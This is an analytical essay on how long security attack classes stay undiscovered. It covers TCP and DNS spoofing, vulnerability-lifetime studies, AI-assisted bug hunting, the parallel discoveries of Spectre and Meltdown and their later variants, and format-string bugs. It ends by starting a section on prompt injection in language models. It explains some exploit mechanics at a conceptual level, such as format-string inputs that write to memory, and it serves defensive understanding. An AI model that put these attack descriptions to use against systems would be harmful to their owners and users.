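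Disbelief better explains the delay for TCP. The classified analysts reportedly thought the attack infeasible, nobody had seen it used, and vendors began to act after an intruder used it on a well-known expert. For DNS, though, real attacks did not lead to a prompt fix. Vixie had seen them by 1995, and the main repair came 13 years later. Unlike those attacks, Kaminsky's worked reliably against almost any domain, and the vendors learned of it together. CERT/CC's records show the first notifications on 21 April 2008, and many patches were ready 11 weeks later, on 8 July.

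Standards are hard to change, and the preferred solution for DNS was especially hard to introduce. DNSSEC, an extension to DNS, has domain owners sign their records cryptographically so that a resolver can recognise a forgery even if it carries the right identifier. In the early 1990s the obstacles included processing power, packet sizes, patents and US export controls on cryptography. Later obstacles were commercial. The Internet Society cites an estimate of 1.2 to 1.5 million euros for introducing DNSSEC at the Polish domain registry and its registrars. Few domain owners signed their records, so providers saw little reason to check signatures, and without those checks owners saw little reason to sign.

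But random ports needed no new standard, so each vendor could introduce them alone. Daniel J. Bernstein had done so in his own DNS software before Kaminsky's discovery. In 1995 Vixie had considered randomising both the identifier and the port, but dismissed the idea because, with 16 bits for each, it was "just too easy to try them all". That is true of the identifier alone, but to try every combination of the two, an attacker would have to deliver about four billion packets before the genuine answer arrived, usually within a fraction of a second.

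Vixie was also cautious about changing software that most of the internet depended on, and he expected DNSSEC to solve the problem soon. He thought it would be in wide use "on the leading edge" within a year and commonplace at least a year after that. If other developers shared his forecast, a partial repair would have seemed hardly worth the risk. Bellovin faced the same choice with TCP in 1996. He also considered cryptographic authentication the right answer, but he published a simpler repair 17 months after the attack on Shimomura.

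## Why the first discovery takes longest

The attack classes described so far are famous and may not be typical. Several groups of researchers have measured how long ordinary flaws stay hidden, using public databases that hold the dates of thousands of them. Most of these flaws belong to classes that people already knew. Even so, the first flaw in a new product often takes longer to discover than the second, although a new product has the most flaws left to find.

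### The honeymoon of new software

Reports of ordinary bugs come fastest just after release, while the easy mistakes are still there, and then slow down. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) checked whether exploitable security flaws follow the same pattern. They matched the release dates of 700 versions of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, web browsers and server programs, with more than 30,000 vulnerabilities made public between January 1999 and January 2008. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw, which they called the honeymoon, with the time from that flaw to the second.

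The first wait was longer than the second in 431 versions, or 62 per cent. The median honeymoon was 110 days, with a range from one day to more than three years. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases alone. If flaws were found at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer in half of the versions and the median ratio would be 1. If the easy flaws were found first, both figures would be lower still.

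Clark and colleagues conclude that the honeymoon before a program's first flaw is found depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the program, and much less on the quality of its code. An attacker has to learn how a program works before finding the first flaw, and can reuse that knowledge to find the next. Their best evidence comes from reused code. Of the first flaws, 77 per cent also affected older versions. People had overlooked these flaws since at least the previous release, so they were probably not easy to find. Yet honeymoons that ended with an old flaw were relatively short. The median honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code.

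Access to the source code did not speed up the first discovery. The median time from release to first discovery was 115 days for open-source programs and 98 days for closed ones. If the same holds for hardware, Meltdown might not have been found much sooner had Intel published its designs.

The figures are less reliable than they look. The overall median ratio of 1.54 should lie between the medians for open-source programs (1.23) and closed ones (1.48), but it is higher than both. The share of versions with a longer first wait also varied from year to year, and was no more than half in 2001 and 2004. When Clark and colleagues included flaws that were already public when a new version came out, the median honeymoon fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0.

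Delays in publication could also produce much of the pattern. If people found flaws in a program randomly at a steady rate, averaging one every 114 days, and each flaw became public 31 days after its discovery, the delay would lengthen the first wait but not the second, because it would postpone both flaws equally. The median honeymoon would then be 110 days, the first wait would be longer than the second in 62 per cent of versions, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second would be about 1.5, even if familiarity had no effect. A constant delay would not explain why the second wait was also longer than the third in some packages, so familiarity may still play a part.

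Clark and colleagues suggest several ways one discovery might speed up the next, but did not test them. The second flaw may resemble the first, the tools built to find the first may work again, or the first discovery may attract other attackers to a program that now looks weak. Meltdown's history includes examples of the first two, since researchers reused methods and tools from the attacks on KASLR.

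### Protocols, hash functions and virtual machines

In *Blood in the Water*, a short position paper for a 2010 workshop, Clark, Blaze and Smith asked whether entire designs have honeymoons, as individual versions of a program do. This is closer to the discovery lag of an attack class than any of the studies of single bugs.

Their clearest example is the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, a short exchange of encrypted messages that two computers use to prove their identities to each other. Most accounts date it to 1978. In 1994 Paul Syverson published a classification of replay attacks, in which an attacker reuses genuine messages. In 1995, 17 years after the protocol, Gavin Lowe published an attack that fitted the classification. In Lowe's attack, a dishonest computer that Alice has chosen to contact passes her messages on to Bob and so poses as her. Four new attacks on the protocol or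 its repaired successors followed in 1996, and four more in 1997.

The order of events suggests that researchers first had to work out what kind of attack to look for, after which individual attacks came quickly. Size and secrecy can't explain those 17 years, because the protocol is only a few messages long and was public from the start, and the academics studying it had good reason to publish any attack they found. As with the keyless cars, the attacker also doesn't have to break the encryption.

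The second example is hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible. According to Clark and colleagues, a very long time passed before MD5 suffered a series of increasingly serious attacks. Academics took at least two years to find a weakness in its relative SHA-0 that the US National Security Agency had already discovered privately.

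The third example, virtual machines, is the least convincing. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that is supposed to keep the programs inside it away from the real one. Virtual machines have been in commercial use since IBM's System/360 Model 67 in the 1960s, and in 2009 Kostya Kortchinsky showed how to break out of a VMware virtual machine. But he used a memory leak in one company's product, and Clark and colleagues plot how long it took to find flaws in versions of VMware, which is the same kind of data as in the larger study.

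This evidence is thin. Clark and colleagues call their own analysis "cursory", and they picked three examples without saying how many other designs they had considered. Because they wanted examples of a honeymoon, they were unlikely to include a design broken within a month and could not include one that nobody has broken. Their chart for Needham-Schroeder begins in 1990, so it misses most of the quiet period. It also counts papers without adjusting for the number of people looking for attacks, which may well have grown. The paper therefore gives reason to suspect that long quiet periods are common, but no estimate of how common or how long they are.

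### How long single bugs stay hidden

The data on single bugs are much better. Programmers record every change to a large open-source program, so researchers can often find both the change that introduced a flaw and the one that removed it. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects written mainly in C or C++. They used the age of the lines around each repair to estimate when the flaw was introduced. On 1,171 flaws of known origin, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable.

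The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. It was about two years in Chromium, the basis of the Google Chrome browser, seven in OpenSSL and almost nine in the network tool Tcpdump. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw's chance of discovery stays about the same however long it has been hidden. An average of 1,501 days implies a chance of about 22 per cent a year. A flaw that has survived for five years is about as likely to be found in the next year as one introduced yesterday, so years of use are no sign that the remaining flaws are about to run out.

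Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for an effect of modern fuzzers, tools that feed random input to a program and that open-source projects adopted widely from about 2016. They expected the average age of repaired flaws to rise while fuzzers uncovered old ones and then to fall. In Linux, the memory errors that fuzzers are best at finding showed no such change compared with other flaws. Even so, one fuzzer has led to more than 3,000 repairs in Linux, most of which never received a CVE number and so were not in the sample.

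Several studies have measured how long bugs last in the Linux kernel, with very different results. *Security bug lifetime* (Kees Cook, 2016) found an average of about five years, close to Jonathan Corbet's 2010 figure. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) included bugs of every kind, few of which had CVE numbers. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) counted a flaw once for each affected version, and old versions often get fixes late.

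| Study of the Linux kernel | What it counts | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 557 security flaws | About 5 years | Not given |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 1,473 security flaws | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Qu | 125,183 bugs of all kinds | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 CVEs, repeated for each affected version | Not given | 5.4 years |

Qu's study also shows how much the result depends on the years sampled. Her first sample contained only bugs that developers repaired in 2025. Those bugs had lasted 2.8 years on average, a figure raised by the many old bugs that happened to come to light that year. She reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from zero for those introduced in 2010 to 69 per cent for those introduced in 2022. The zero for 2010 is hard to believe, because her data include only repairs in which developers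 named the change at fault, and they probably did so less often in the early years.

Most of these years pass before anyone knows about the flaw. In *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023), the median time from a flaw's first public mention to its repair was 34 days, though the sample excluded repairs that took more than a year.

These lifetimes measure how long individual bugs survive, not how long an attack class stays undiscovered. A buffer overflow introduced in 2015 and removed in 2019 lasted four years, but the class had been well known since the Morris worm of 1988. People searching for the bug knew what it looked like and had tools for finding it. Discovery can therefore take years even when a description of the class is available.

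A class does not necessarily take longer to discover than a typical bug. Suppose that 100 unrelated programs each contain one flaw of the same kind, and that each flaw has the average lifetime of 1,501 days. The first of the 100 would turn up after about 15 days. If finding an example were the hard part, the most widespread classes would be discovered fastest. Yet relay attacks worked on keyless cars from eight manufacturers, and Spectre on billions of devices, and both took more than a decade to discover. Examples were common, so the delay came from nobody thinking to test the assumptions behind them. This fits the explanation from familiarity better than any explanation based on the number or difficulty of the flaws.

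### Old bugs and AI tools

Since 2025, AI tools have made it much cheaper to search for known kinds of flaw. In November 1998 the programmer Niels Provos added a feature for TCP connections to OpenBSD, an operating system that receives unusually close security review. His code compared two numbers incorrectly, so certain sequence numbers could crash the machine. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos 2026) recounts how Anthropic's model Mythos found the mistake in April 2026, after 27 years. Provos then reproduced the result with his own software and three other models, and he estimates that such an audit costs between tens of dollars and the low hundreds. His reproduction is weaker evidence than the original find because he already knew about the bug.

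Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

The result for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, was more modest. According to its lead developer, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos then reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. The developer adds that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find, so the result may reflect the state of curl's code by then as much as Mythos's ability.

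A clean-up on this scale will probably distort the statistics for a while. When tools uncover old flaws, the average age of the flaws repaired each year rises, as in Qu's sample from 2025, even though the software is getting safer.

None of these accounts describes a new attack class. Curl's developer wrote in May 2026 that AI tools find "the usual and established kind of errors" and that his project had not seen one report a new kind of error. Provos's bug was a faulty integer comparison, a type of mistake programmers have known about for decades. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

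These reports come from three projects, and the searches were not well suited to finding a new class. The curl search used the project's past vulnerabilities to guide the hunt for similar ones. All three searches examined source code, which would not reveal a weakness such as Spectre because the code it exploits contains no mistake. If familiarity explains the honeymoon, AI tools should shorten it, since a model can read an entire program on the day of its release. But to find a new class, a model would have to test an assumption that the programmers never wrote down.

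## Independent discovery at nearly the same time

For 22 years, nobody published a test of whether a processor's memory protection held for work the processor would later discard. In 2017, several people ran such tests within a few months of each other. The title slide of Lipp and colleagues' conference talk on Meltdown in August 2018 listed twelve researchers from universities and companies in several countries. Many had started in separate groups, but some of those groups had been following each other's work.

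### Who found the attacks, and how

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero was the first to report Spectre and Meltdown. A Taipei Times feature based on interviews with several of the researchers dates his discovery of both attacks to April 2017. Published research on branch prediction had partly inspired him. *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel* (Horn, 2018) describes three variants, with exploits that worked against real software on a few Intel and AMD processors.

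Paul Kocher, who published the first timing attacks in the 1990s, helped find Spectre after he left a full-time job at the chip company Rambus and began studying how designers trade security for speed. The month of his discovery is unclear, but nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that another group's work led him to it.

Anders Fogh's day job was mostly malware and incident response, so he studied processors in his spare time. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) recalls that around New Year 2017, while preparing a talk, he connected speculative execution with his earlier work. In March, in the audience at a security conference, he got a Spectre-style attack to work on code he had added to another researcher's program. If he remembers correctly, this was a month before Horn's discovery, but he did not publish it. He returned to Meltdown in July, when an injury to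 his climbing partner gave him more free evenings. After wasting time on complicated experiments, he simplified the test as far as he could, and he blames that simplification for the test's failure. He published the failed attempt on 28 July as *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017).

One evening in late November, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer who worked at the German company Cyberus Technology, discussed Fogh's post with friends in Dresden. He tried the idea when he got home and had working code by two in the morning. Cyberus did not know about Horn's report, but its work started from Fogh's idea.

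Fogh had discussed the same idea in person with Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology in August 2016, with Gruss's colleague Michael Schwarz that November and with their team again in March 2017. Gruss thought that the chipmakers would have caught such an obvious hole in testing, and everyone was busy with other projects. On 4 May Gruss (2017) sent KAISER, the team's defence against the attacks on KASLR, to the Linux developers under the heading *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64* and copied Fogh.

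That autumn, the Graz team noticed programmers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard on KAISER, sometimes without explaining why. According to Gruss, Amazon found that one patch made certain operations take about 400 per cent longer, yet still wanted every Linux user to have it. Accepting that slowdown made no sense if the patch only protected KASLR. The team concluded that the companies were hiding a much more serious attack, ran its own tests on 3 December, and found Meltdown worked. The companies had been preparing for the attacks that Horn reported to Intel on 1 June.

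Cyberus and Graz both contacted Intel in early December, and on the 13th Intel told them that others had already reported the problem. On this evidence, Horn and Kocher worked independently. Cyberus got its starting point from Fogh, and Graz drew partly on both Fogh and Horn, but neither group had seen a working attack.

### Fogh's explanation

Fogh compares research on processors to mapping an unknown country. Researchers start from known results, explore a little further and add what they find. Most of this work is academic and therefore well documented, so researchers see much the same edge of the map and tend to choose the same next step.

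He argues that by the end of 2016, work on KASLR, branch prediction and the pipeline (the series of stages through which a processor passes its instructions) had "surrounded" Meltdown "on all sides", leaving "a single blind spot on the map".

Fogh's own history with Gruss is some evidence for this. In 2015, Gruss announced that he could cause Rowhammer bit flips from JavaScript, and Fogh worked out the method the evening before Gruss published it. The two then independently studied the same leak in memory chips and the same way of breaking KASLR, and eventually decided to collaborate. Fogh admits that the story is "a freaky one", and Gruss's announcement had prompted the first overlap. But repeated overlaps on smaller results are what one would expect if researchers were getting the same ideas from the same published work.

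The explanation predicts where researchers would look better than it predicts when they would look. The Graz team knew the literature as well as anyone and had heard the idea several times, yet it put off the decisive test for over a year. Fogh thinks most researchers did not believe there was a bug in the blind spot. He also acknowledges that others would choose different papers for the map.

### How unlikely was the coincidence?

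A simple calculation helps separate the late start of this research from the closeness of the four discoveries. It gives the chance that four dates, falling independently and at random over *T* years, all fit into some shorter window whose length is a fraction *f* of *T*.

Any of the four dates can be the earliest. If the earliest date falls more than one window before the end of the period, each of the other three has a chance *f* of falling within the window that follows it, so this case contributes 4(1 − *f*)*f*³. Otherwise all four dates fall in the last window of the period, which has a chance of *f*⁴. The total is 4*f*³ − 3*f*⁴.

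About eight months passed between Horn's discovery in April and the Graz test in December. If the period starts with the Pentium Pro, it lasts 22 years, *f* is about 0.03, and the chance is about 1 in 9,000. But few people were studying leaks from speculation for most of those years. If the period starts in 2013, with the first timing attacks on KASLR, it lasts about four years, *f* is one sixth, and the chance is about 1 in 60.

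Much of the apparent coincidence therefore comes from the field's late start. Once many researchers were studying processors, discoveries within the same year were far less surprising. Leaving out the groups that had hints raises the chance of such close dates further, to 3*f*² − 2*f*³ for three dates and 2*f* − *f*² for two.

| Dates treated as independent | Chance over 22 years | Chance over 4 years |
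|---|---|---|
| Horn, Kocher, Cyberus and Graz | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 60 |
| Horn, Kocher and Cyberus | 1 in 370 | 1 in 14 |
| Horn and Kocher | 1 in 17 | 1 in 3 |

Even these figures probably exaggerate the coincidence. People notice and write about clusters, but not about discoveries that nobody duplicated. If twenty attack classes each had a 1 in 60 chance of producing such a cluster, the chance of at least one would be better than one in four. The groups also read the same papers, several of which appeared in 2016, so their dates were not equally likely to fall anywhere in the four years.

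The publication of Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018 also ruled out independent discoveries after that date. Horn made his discovery in April 2017, so any later one had to follow within about nine months, which partly explains why the dates are so close. It is more informative that other groups succeeded at all in those nine months, when one might have expected none to.

### How often people rediscover single bugs

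The same limit affects studies of ordinary flaws, since people seldom report a flaw after its repair is public. In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that a product contains so many flaws that two people will rarely find the same one. If so, a researcher who publishes a flaw mostly tells attackers about something they would not have found themselves. Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws with a credited reporter, 14 (7.7 per cent) had two or three reporters, at least one of whom confirmed having worked independently. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report and usually seemed to prepare a patch in less than three months, which limited the time for a second report.

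Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws in Android, Firefox, Chrome and the OpenSSL library, nearly all of high or critical severity. Of these flaws, 340 (12.7 per cent) had reports from at least two parties. The rate was 21.9 per cent for Android, 14 per cent for Firefox and 10.8 per cent for Chrome, but only 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, where records were poor. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that Google and a Finnish company found within days of each other in 2014, does not count as a rediscovery in this sample because OpenSSL credited only one of them.

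The results depend heavily on what counts as a duplicate. Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave Chrome's rate as 6.2 per cent in slides for the 2017 Black Hat conference and as 10.8 per cent in the revised paper that October. Chrome's database had labelled some reports as duplicates when the same person, or Google's automatic testing system, had submitted both. For the revision, the researchers checked these by hand and counted only reports from different parties.

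In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined flaws that their finders had kept secret, using a private research group's data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. After a year, others had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of these flaws. The average time from private discovery to public disclosure was 6.9 years, but a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.5 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5.

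These two RAND figures seem to conflict, because at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that more than 13 per cent of the flaws became public each year. Ablon explains in conference slides how the researchers reached 5.7 per cent. At the end of each year, they counted how many flaws in the stock had become public, and then took the median of the yearly percentages. The stock included flaws the group had found shortly before the count, which others had had little time to rediscover. The average life may also include flaws that became public for other reasons. Even so, the chance of losing a secret over a full year is probably higher than 5.7 per cent, and may be close to the rate that Herr and colleagues found.

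A real difference remains over shorter periods. Within 90 days, the RAND rate was 0.87 per cent, compared with about 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20 per cent for Android. The private group selected flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, and these may be harder to find than the ones people report to vendors. This is consistent with figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, where researchers rediscovered 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws but over 25 per cent of those in the next two grades. Two people who report bugs to a vendor may also be using similar tools on the same new feature, whereas RAND compared one group's private stock with everything that became public.

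None of these studies measures how often two groups discover the same flaw and both keep it secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that critics of government stockpiles worry most about this case. Data from public disclosures may overstate the risk if rival intelligence agencies search in different places. The data also don't cover theft, which lets an adversary obtain a flaw without rediscovering it.

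### Keeping a new attack class secret

Rediscovery rates for single bugs are a poor guide to attack classes. Rescorla expected few rediscoveries because a program has many flaws and two searchers will usually find different ones. Two searchers are more likely to find the same attack class, since they can discover it while studying different products. One researcher might have found Spectre on an Intel processor and another on an ARM design. Ozment adds that once a new class is known, many people look for it in the same popular products and find the same obvious examples.

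Researchers had also already published most of the work needed for an attack. Prescher turned Fogh's failed attempt into a working attack in one night, and the suspicion that large companies were hiding something was enough for the Graz team to find one. An attacker could have read the same blog post and the same Linux patches. Outside processors, several people reported prompt injection in language models at nearly the same time as each other.

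Secrecy can still give a discoverer more time, as it did for the US National Security Agency with the weakness in SHA-0. But the agency had specialists and unpublished knowledge that outsiders lacked, while Horn, Kocher and Fogh could all build on public papers. A company that discovers a new attack class using public research should assume that other groups can find it too, and that one may already have done so without telling anyone. At least two more groups found Meltdown during the seven months between Horn's report to Intel and publication.

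## Bursts of variants after a class is disclosed

Spectre and Meltdown appeared 22 years after the Pentium Pro, and more attacks of the same class followed within months. Horn described three kinds in January 2018, and later that year *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) listed twelve.

Before the disclosure, a researcher had to doubt an unwritten assumption to find an attack. Afterwards, anyone could study the published attacks to see which parts were interchangeable. In *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, Randal (2023) explains that a Spectre attack needs a prediction that the attacker can influence and a shared part of the processor that keeps a trace, and that potentially any predictor and any shared part will do. The survey lists seven ways to start the speculation and thirteen channels for reading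 the trace, which makes 91 pairs. A research group can work through these pairs, though some may be impossible.

Researchers soon had tools to search for variants, such as Transynther, which randomly recombines pieces of known Meltdown-type attacks. According to *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), earlier automatic tests of finished processors either looked for relatives of known attacks or stayed within a single security domain, so they were better suited to finding variants. Academic interest also grew, and in 2023 Randal referred to hundreds of published papers.

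### A count by year

Any count depends on what one treats as a separate attack. The table covers attacks on Intel and AMD processors after the original Spectre and Meltdown. It leaves out ordinary side channels and studies that only use a known variant in a new setting or with a new channel. Flaws announced together under one name count as one attack. Another person might reasonably add or remove one or two attacks in most years.

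| Year | Number | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Variant 3a; variant 4; Lazy FP; variants 1.1 and 1.2; return-stack attacks; Foreshadow; the set found by Canella and colleagues |
| 2019 | 3 | Data sampling (RIDL, ZombieLoad, Fallout); SWAPGS; TSX Asynchronous Abort |
| 2020 | 4 | CacheOut; Vector Register Sampling; Load Value Injection; CrossTalk |
| 2021 | 4 | Predictive Store Forwarding; two attacks based on machine clears; two separate Meltdown-like flaws in AMD processors |
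| 2022 | 4 | Branch History Injection; straight-line speculation on AMD; MMIO Stale Data; Retbleed |
| 2023 | 5 | Cross-Thread Return Address Predictions; Zenbleed; Inception; Downfall; SLAM |
| 2024 | 4 | GhostRace; Register File Data Sampling; a new form of Branch History Injection; Indirector |
| 2025 | 4 | Training Solo; Branch Privilege Injection; Transient Scheduler Attacks; VMScape |
| 2026, to early October | 2 | Floating Point Divider State Sampling; Branch Target Reuse |

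The first year was the busiest, but new attacks continued to appear at an average of four a year from 2019 to 2025. Two appeared in the first nine months of 2026, which is too small a number to establish a decline. Counting attacks on other makers' processors would raise the total. In August 2026, for example, researchers in Germany and Belgium reported that the four main kinds of Spectre worked on commercial processors of the newer RISC-V design.

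### Foreshadow and data sampling

*The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss, 2020) reports that researchers expected more variants of Spectre from the start but thought Meltdown was a one-off until Foreshadow showed otherwise in August 2018.

Foreshadow's first target was SGX, an Intel feature that keeps part of a program's memory, called an enclave, secret even from the operating system. The original Meltdown failed there because a forbidden read of an enclave returned a dummy value and raised no exception. Foreshadow changed the page table to mark the enclave's memory as absent, so a read did raise an exception and the processor stopped translating the address. But the processor had already passed the partly translated address to the cache nearest the core, which supplied any matching data regardless of permissions. Another version let a virtual machine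 read everything in that cache, including data from other virtual machines on the same computer.

The data-sampling attacks of 2019 exploited the small buffers that hold data on its way between the core and the caches. In certain circumstances, a vulnerable processor briefly gave a program whatever an earlier operation had left in a buffer. The attacker could not choose which address to read, but could collect leftover data until some of it was useful. Randal notes that RIDL, one of these attacks, defeated the Linux repair based on KAISER. It also defeated part of Intel's response to Foreshadow, which was to empty the nearest cache.

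### Testing the empty branches

Canella and colleagues looked for new attacks by arranging the known ones in a tree. They separated attacks that follow a wrong prediction (Spectre) from attacks that follow an exception (Meltdown), then divided the Spectre attacks by predictor and by how the attacker trains it. The attacker can train the predictor from inside the victim's program or from another program, using either the targeted branch or a different branch that the predictor confuses with it. Each predictor trained in this way has four combinations.

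Researchers had demonstrated only one of four ways to train the predictor behind Spectre variant 1, which is to train the targeted branch inside the victim's program. Canella and colleagues tried the other three, and all worked on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. An attacker can therefore train the predictor without first running the victim's code, which matters for an enclave that will run only once. For the predictor behind variant 2, only one way had not been demonstrated, in which the victim's own normal use of a branch does the training. Emptying the predictor before the victim runs, a common defence, may not stop this.

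Four of the paper's six new attacks came from these four gaps. The other two were Meltdown-type attacks, which the researchers found by triggering exceptions that nobody had tested properly. One bypassed protection keys, which let a program lock part of its own memory. The other bypassed instructions that check whether a position lies inside a list, and was the first Meltdown-type attack to work on AMD processors, which many people had assumed were immune.

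Six further ideas for variants failed. After a division by zero, for example, the processor carried on with a result of zero, so there was no secret data to leak. Reads beyond a segment limit, an older form of memory protection, also leaked nothing. Canella and colleagues warned that their experiments might have been at fault. This caution was justified for segment limits, since Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss report that by 2020 another group had found a Meltdown variant that bypasses them on AMD processors.

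The tree also had no dimension for which buffer the data came from, which the data-sampling attacks depended on. It sorted attacks by what triggered them, and Canella and colleagues raised the question of the source buffer only as future work. A systematic search can fill the gaps between known attacks, but only along the dimensions its designers have thought of.

### Which defences lasted

Meltdown was fairly easy to fix in new hardware. A processor that supplies a zero when a permission check fails leaks no data, even if it raises the exception later. Canella and colleagues could not reproduce the original attack on Intel's Whiskey Lake design, which had the new protection, but three related attacks still worked on the same processor. *Store-to-Leak Forwarding* (2019) reported leaks on "Meltdown-resistant CPUs", and in 2020 CacheOut bypassed protections that Intel had built into Whiskey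 Lake against data sampling.

Whether processor makers have Meltdown-type flaws under control depends partly on how the flaws are classified. Randal calls them tractable, but treats data sampling separately because neither an exception nor a prediction triggers it. Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss count data sampling as Meltdown-type. Under their classification, the flaws look less under control, since new sampling attacks were still appearing in 2026.

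Spectre's defences fared worse. Spectre exploits reads that the victim is allowed to make, so the processor has no failed permission check at which to stop. Google's retpoline, an early defence, replaced vulnerable jumps with return instructions. Processors predict these with a separate small stack of return addresses, which retpoline's designers assumed attackers could not influence. The return-stack attacks disproved this within the year. Some processors also fall back on the ordinary jump predictor when the stack is empty. Canella and colleagues had described this fallback in their survey, and Intel had proposed a workaround, but Retbleed still used the fallback to defeat retpoline in 2022.

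Intel and AMD also added enhanced IBRS, a hardware feature that protects the record of jump destinations to stop ordinary programs from influencing the kernel's predictions. In 2022 Branch History Injection got past it by training a different record, the history of recent branches. In May 2025 Training Solo broke this isolation again, even on Intel's latest design, and Branch Privilege Injection affected every Intel generation from the ninth onwards. VMScape followed that September, letting a virtual machine steal data from the software that hosts it.

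Branch Target Reuse, announced in September 2026, was the first practical attack in which the targeted branch itself trains the predictor that variant 2 exploits. Canella and colleagues had identified this kind of attack as a gap almost eight years earlier. On the Intel machines tested, the attack recovered the scrambled administrator password from Linux within minutes.

In *Transient execution vulnerabilities in the security context of server hardware*, Randal (2023) concluded that eliminating speculation was still the only reliable countermeasure to Spectre and that further variants were highly probable. The prediction of more variants was safe after five years of steady discoveries, and researchers found more over the next two years.

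### Format-string bugs

Bursts also happen in software, where one careless habit can affect thousands of programs. The C function `printf` prints text according to a template. In `printf("%s", name)`, the template is `%s`, which the function replaces with the name. A programmer in a hurry may write `printf(name)`, which gives the same result for ordinary names but uses the name itself as the template. If a visitor enters `%x` as a name, the function prints a value from the program's memory. Entering `%n` makes it write to memory, which can let an attacker take control of the program. As with SQL injection, the design mixes instructions with data.

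C dates from the early 1970s, and its 1989 standard includes `%n`. By the usual account, the security community began to notice the danger in September 1999, when a mailing-list post described an attack on the file server ProFTPD. Few people reacted until June 2000, when an attack on wu-ftpd, a more widely used file server, became public. In the following months, researchers found the same mistake in many common Unix programs.

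Once people knew what to look for, they could easily find more cases by scanning source code for calls to `printf` without a fixed template. In the burst of processor variants, by contrast, most needed a new idea. Programmers could fix each unsafe `printf` call by adding a few characters, and compilers could warn about new ones.

### Attention or new weaknesses?

These bursts may reflect researchers' attention more than any change in the number of weaknesses. In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018), the security writer Bruce Schneier repeats his forecast from that January that more attacks would come, because the first ones had shown researchers where to look. He also expected worse attacks that would change or delete data. Load Value Injection partly matched that expectation in 2020 by feeding false values into a victim's transient execution, but most of the later attacks only read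 data.

The number of variants also depends on how they are named. Schneier reported seven new attacks from a paper by Canella and colleagues, who claim six in a later version. They also reclassified "Spectre variant 1.2" as a form of Meltdown because an exception triggers it.

Researchers' increased attention explains the timing of the variants well, because many of the weaknesses were already present in processors on sale in January 2018 and researchers found them when they looked. But a sound processor would not leak however closely researchers examined it, and the six failed experiments suggest that looking does not always produce an attack. Some weaknesses were also new, since nobody could have bypassed enhanced IBRS before Intel and AMD introduced it.

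The steady rate of four a year is harder to interpret. It may depend more on the number of research groups and the time a paper takes than on how many weaknesses are left. If few are left, the count should eventually fall, but better tools could keep it up for a while. The paper that reported Floating Point Divider State Sampling in April 2026 presented an automatic detection tool, and *ProcReverser* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to work out the hidden structure of processors.

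### Judging a class in its first year

Even if attention explains the whole pattern, the first attack is a poor guide to the size of a class. Anyone who treated Meltdown as a single flaw when planning in January 2018 would have needed a new plan by August. An early count of the places to repair can be just as misleading. In April 2018 the Linux kernel had special protection against Spectre variant 1 at about 15 places in its code. About a year later, Canella and colleagues counted around 120, and the number was still rising.

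The same problem affects tests of defences. Counting the original Spectre and Meltdown, the table has 39 entries, nine of them from 2018. A defence that stopped every attack published by the end of that year had therefore been tested against less than a quarter of those known by October 2026. A better early test is whether the defence removes the cause of the leak. Canella and colleagues criticised many of the first proposals for blocking only one channel, usually the cache, and leaving the attacker free to use another.

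## Attack classes found in language models

SQL injection and format-string bugs arise because a program mixes instructions with data. Prompt injection, the best-known attack on language models, has the same cause. It became public in September 2022, 27 months after OpenAI first offered other companies access to its language model GPT-3. Researchers have since found other attacks, some within a few months of the feature that made them possible and some only after about four years.

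### One stream of text

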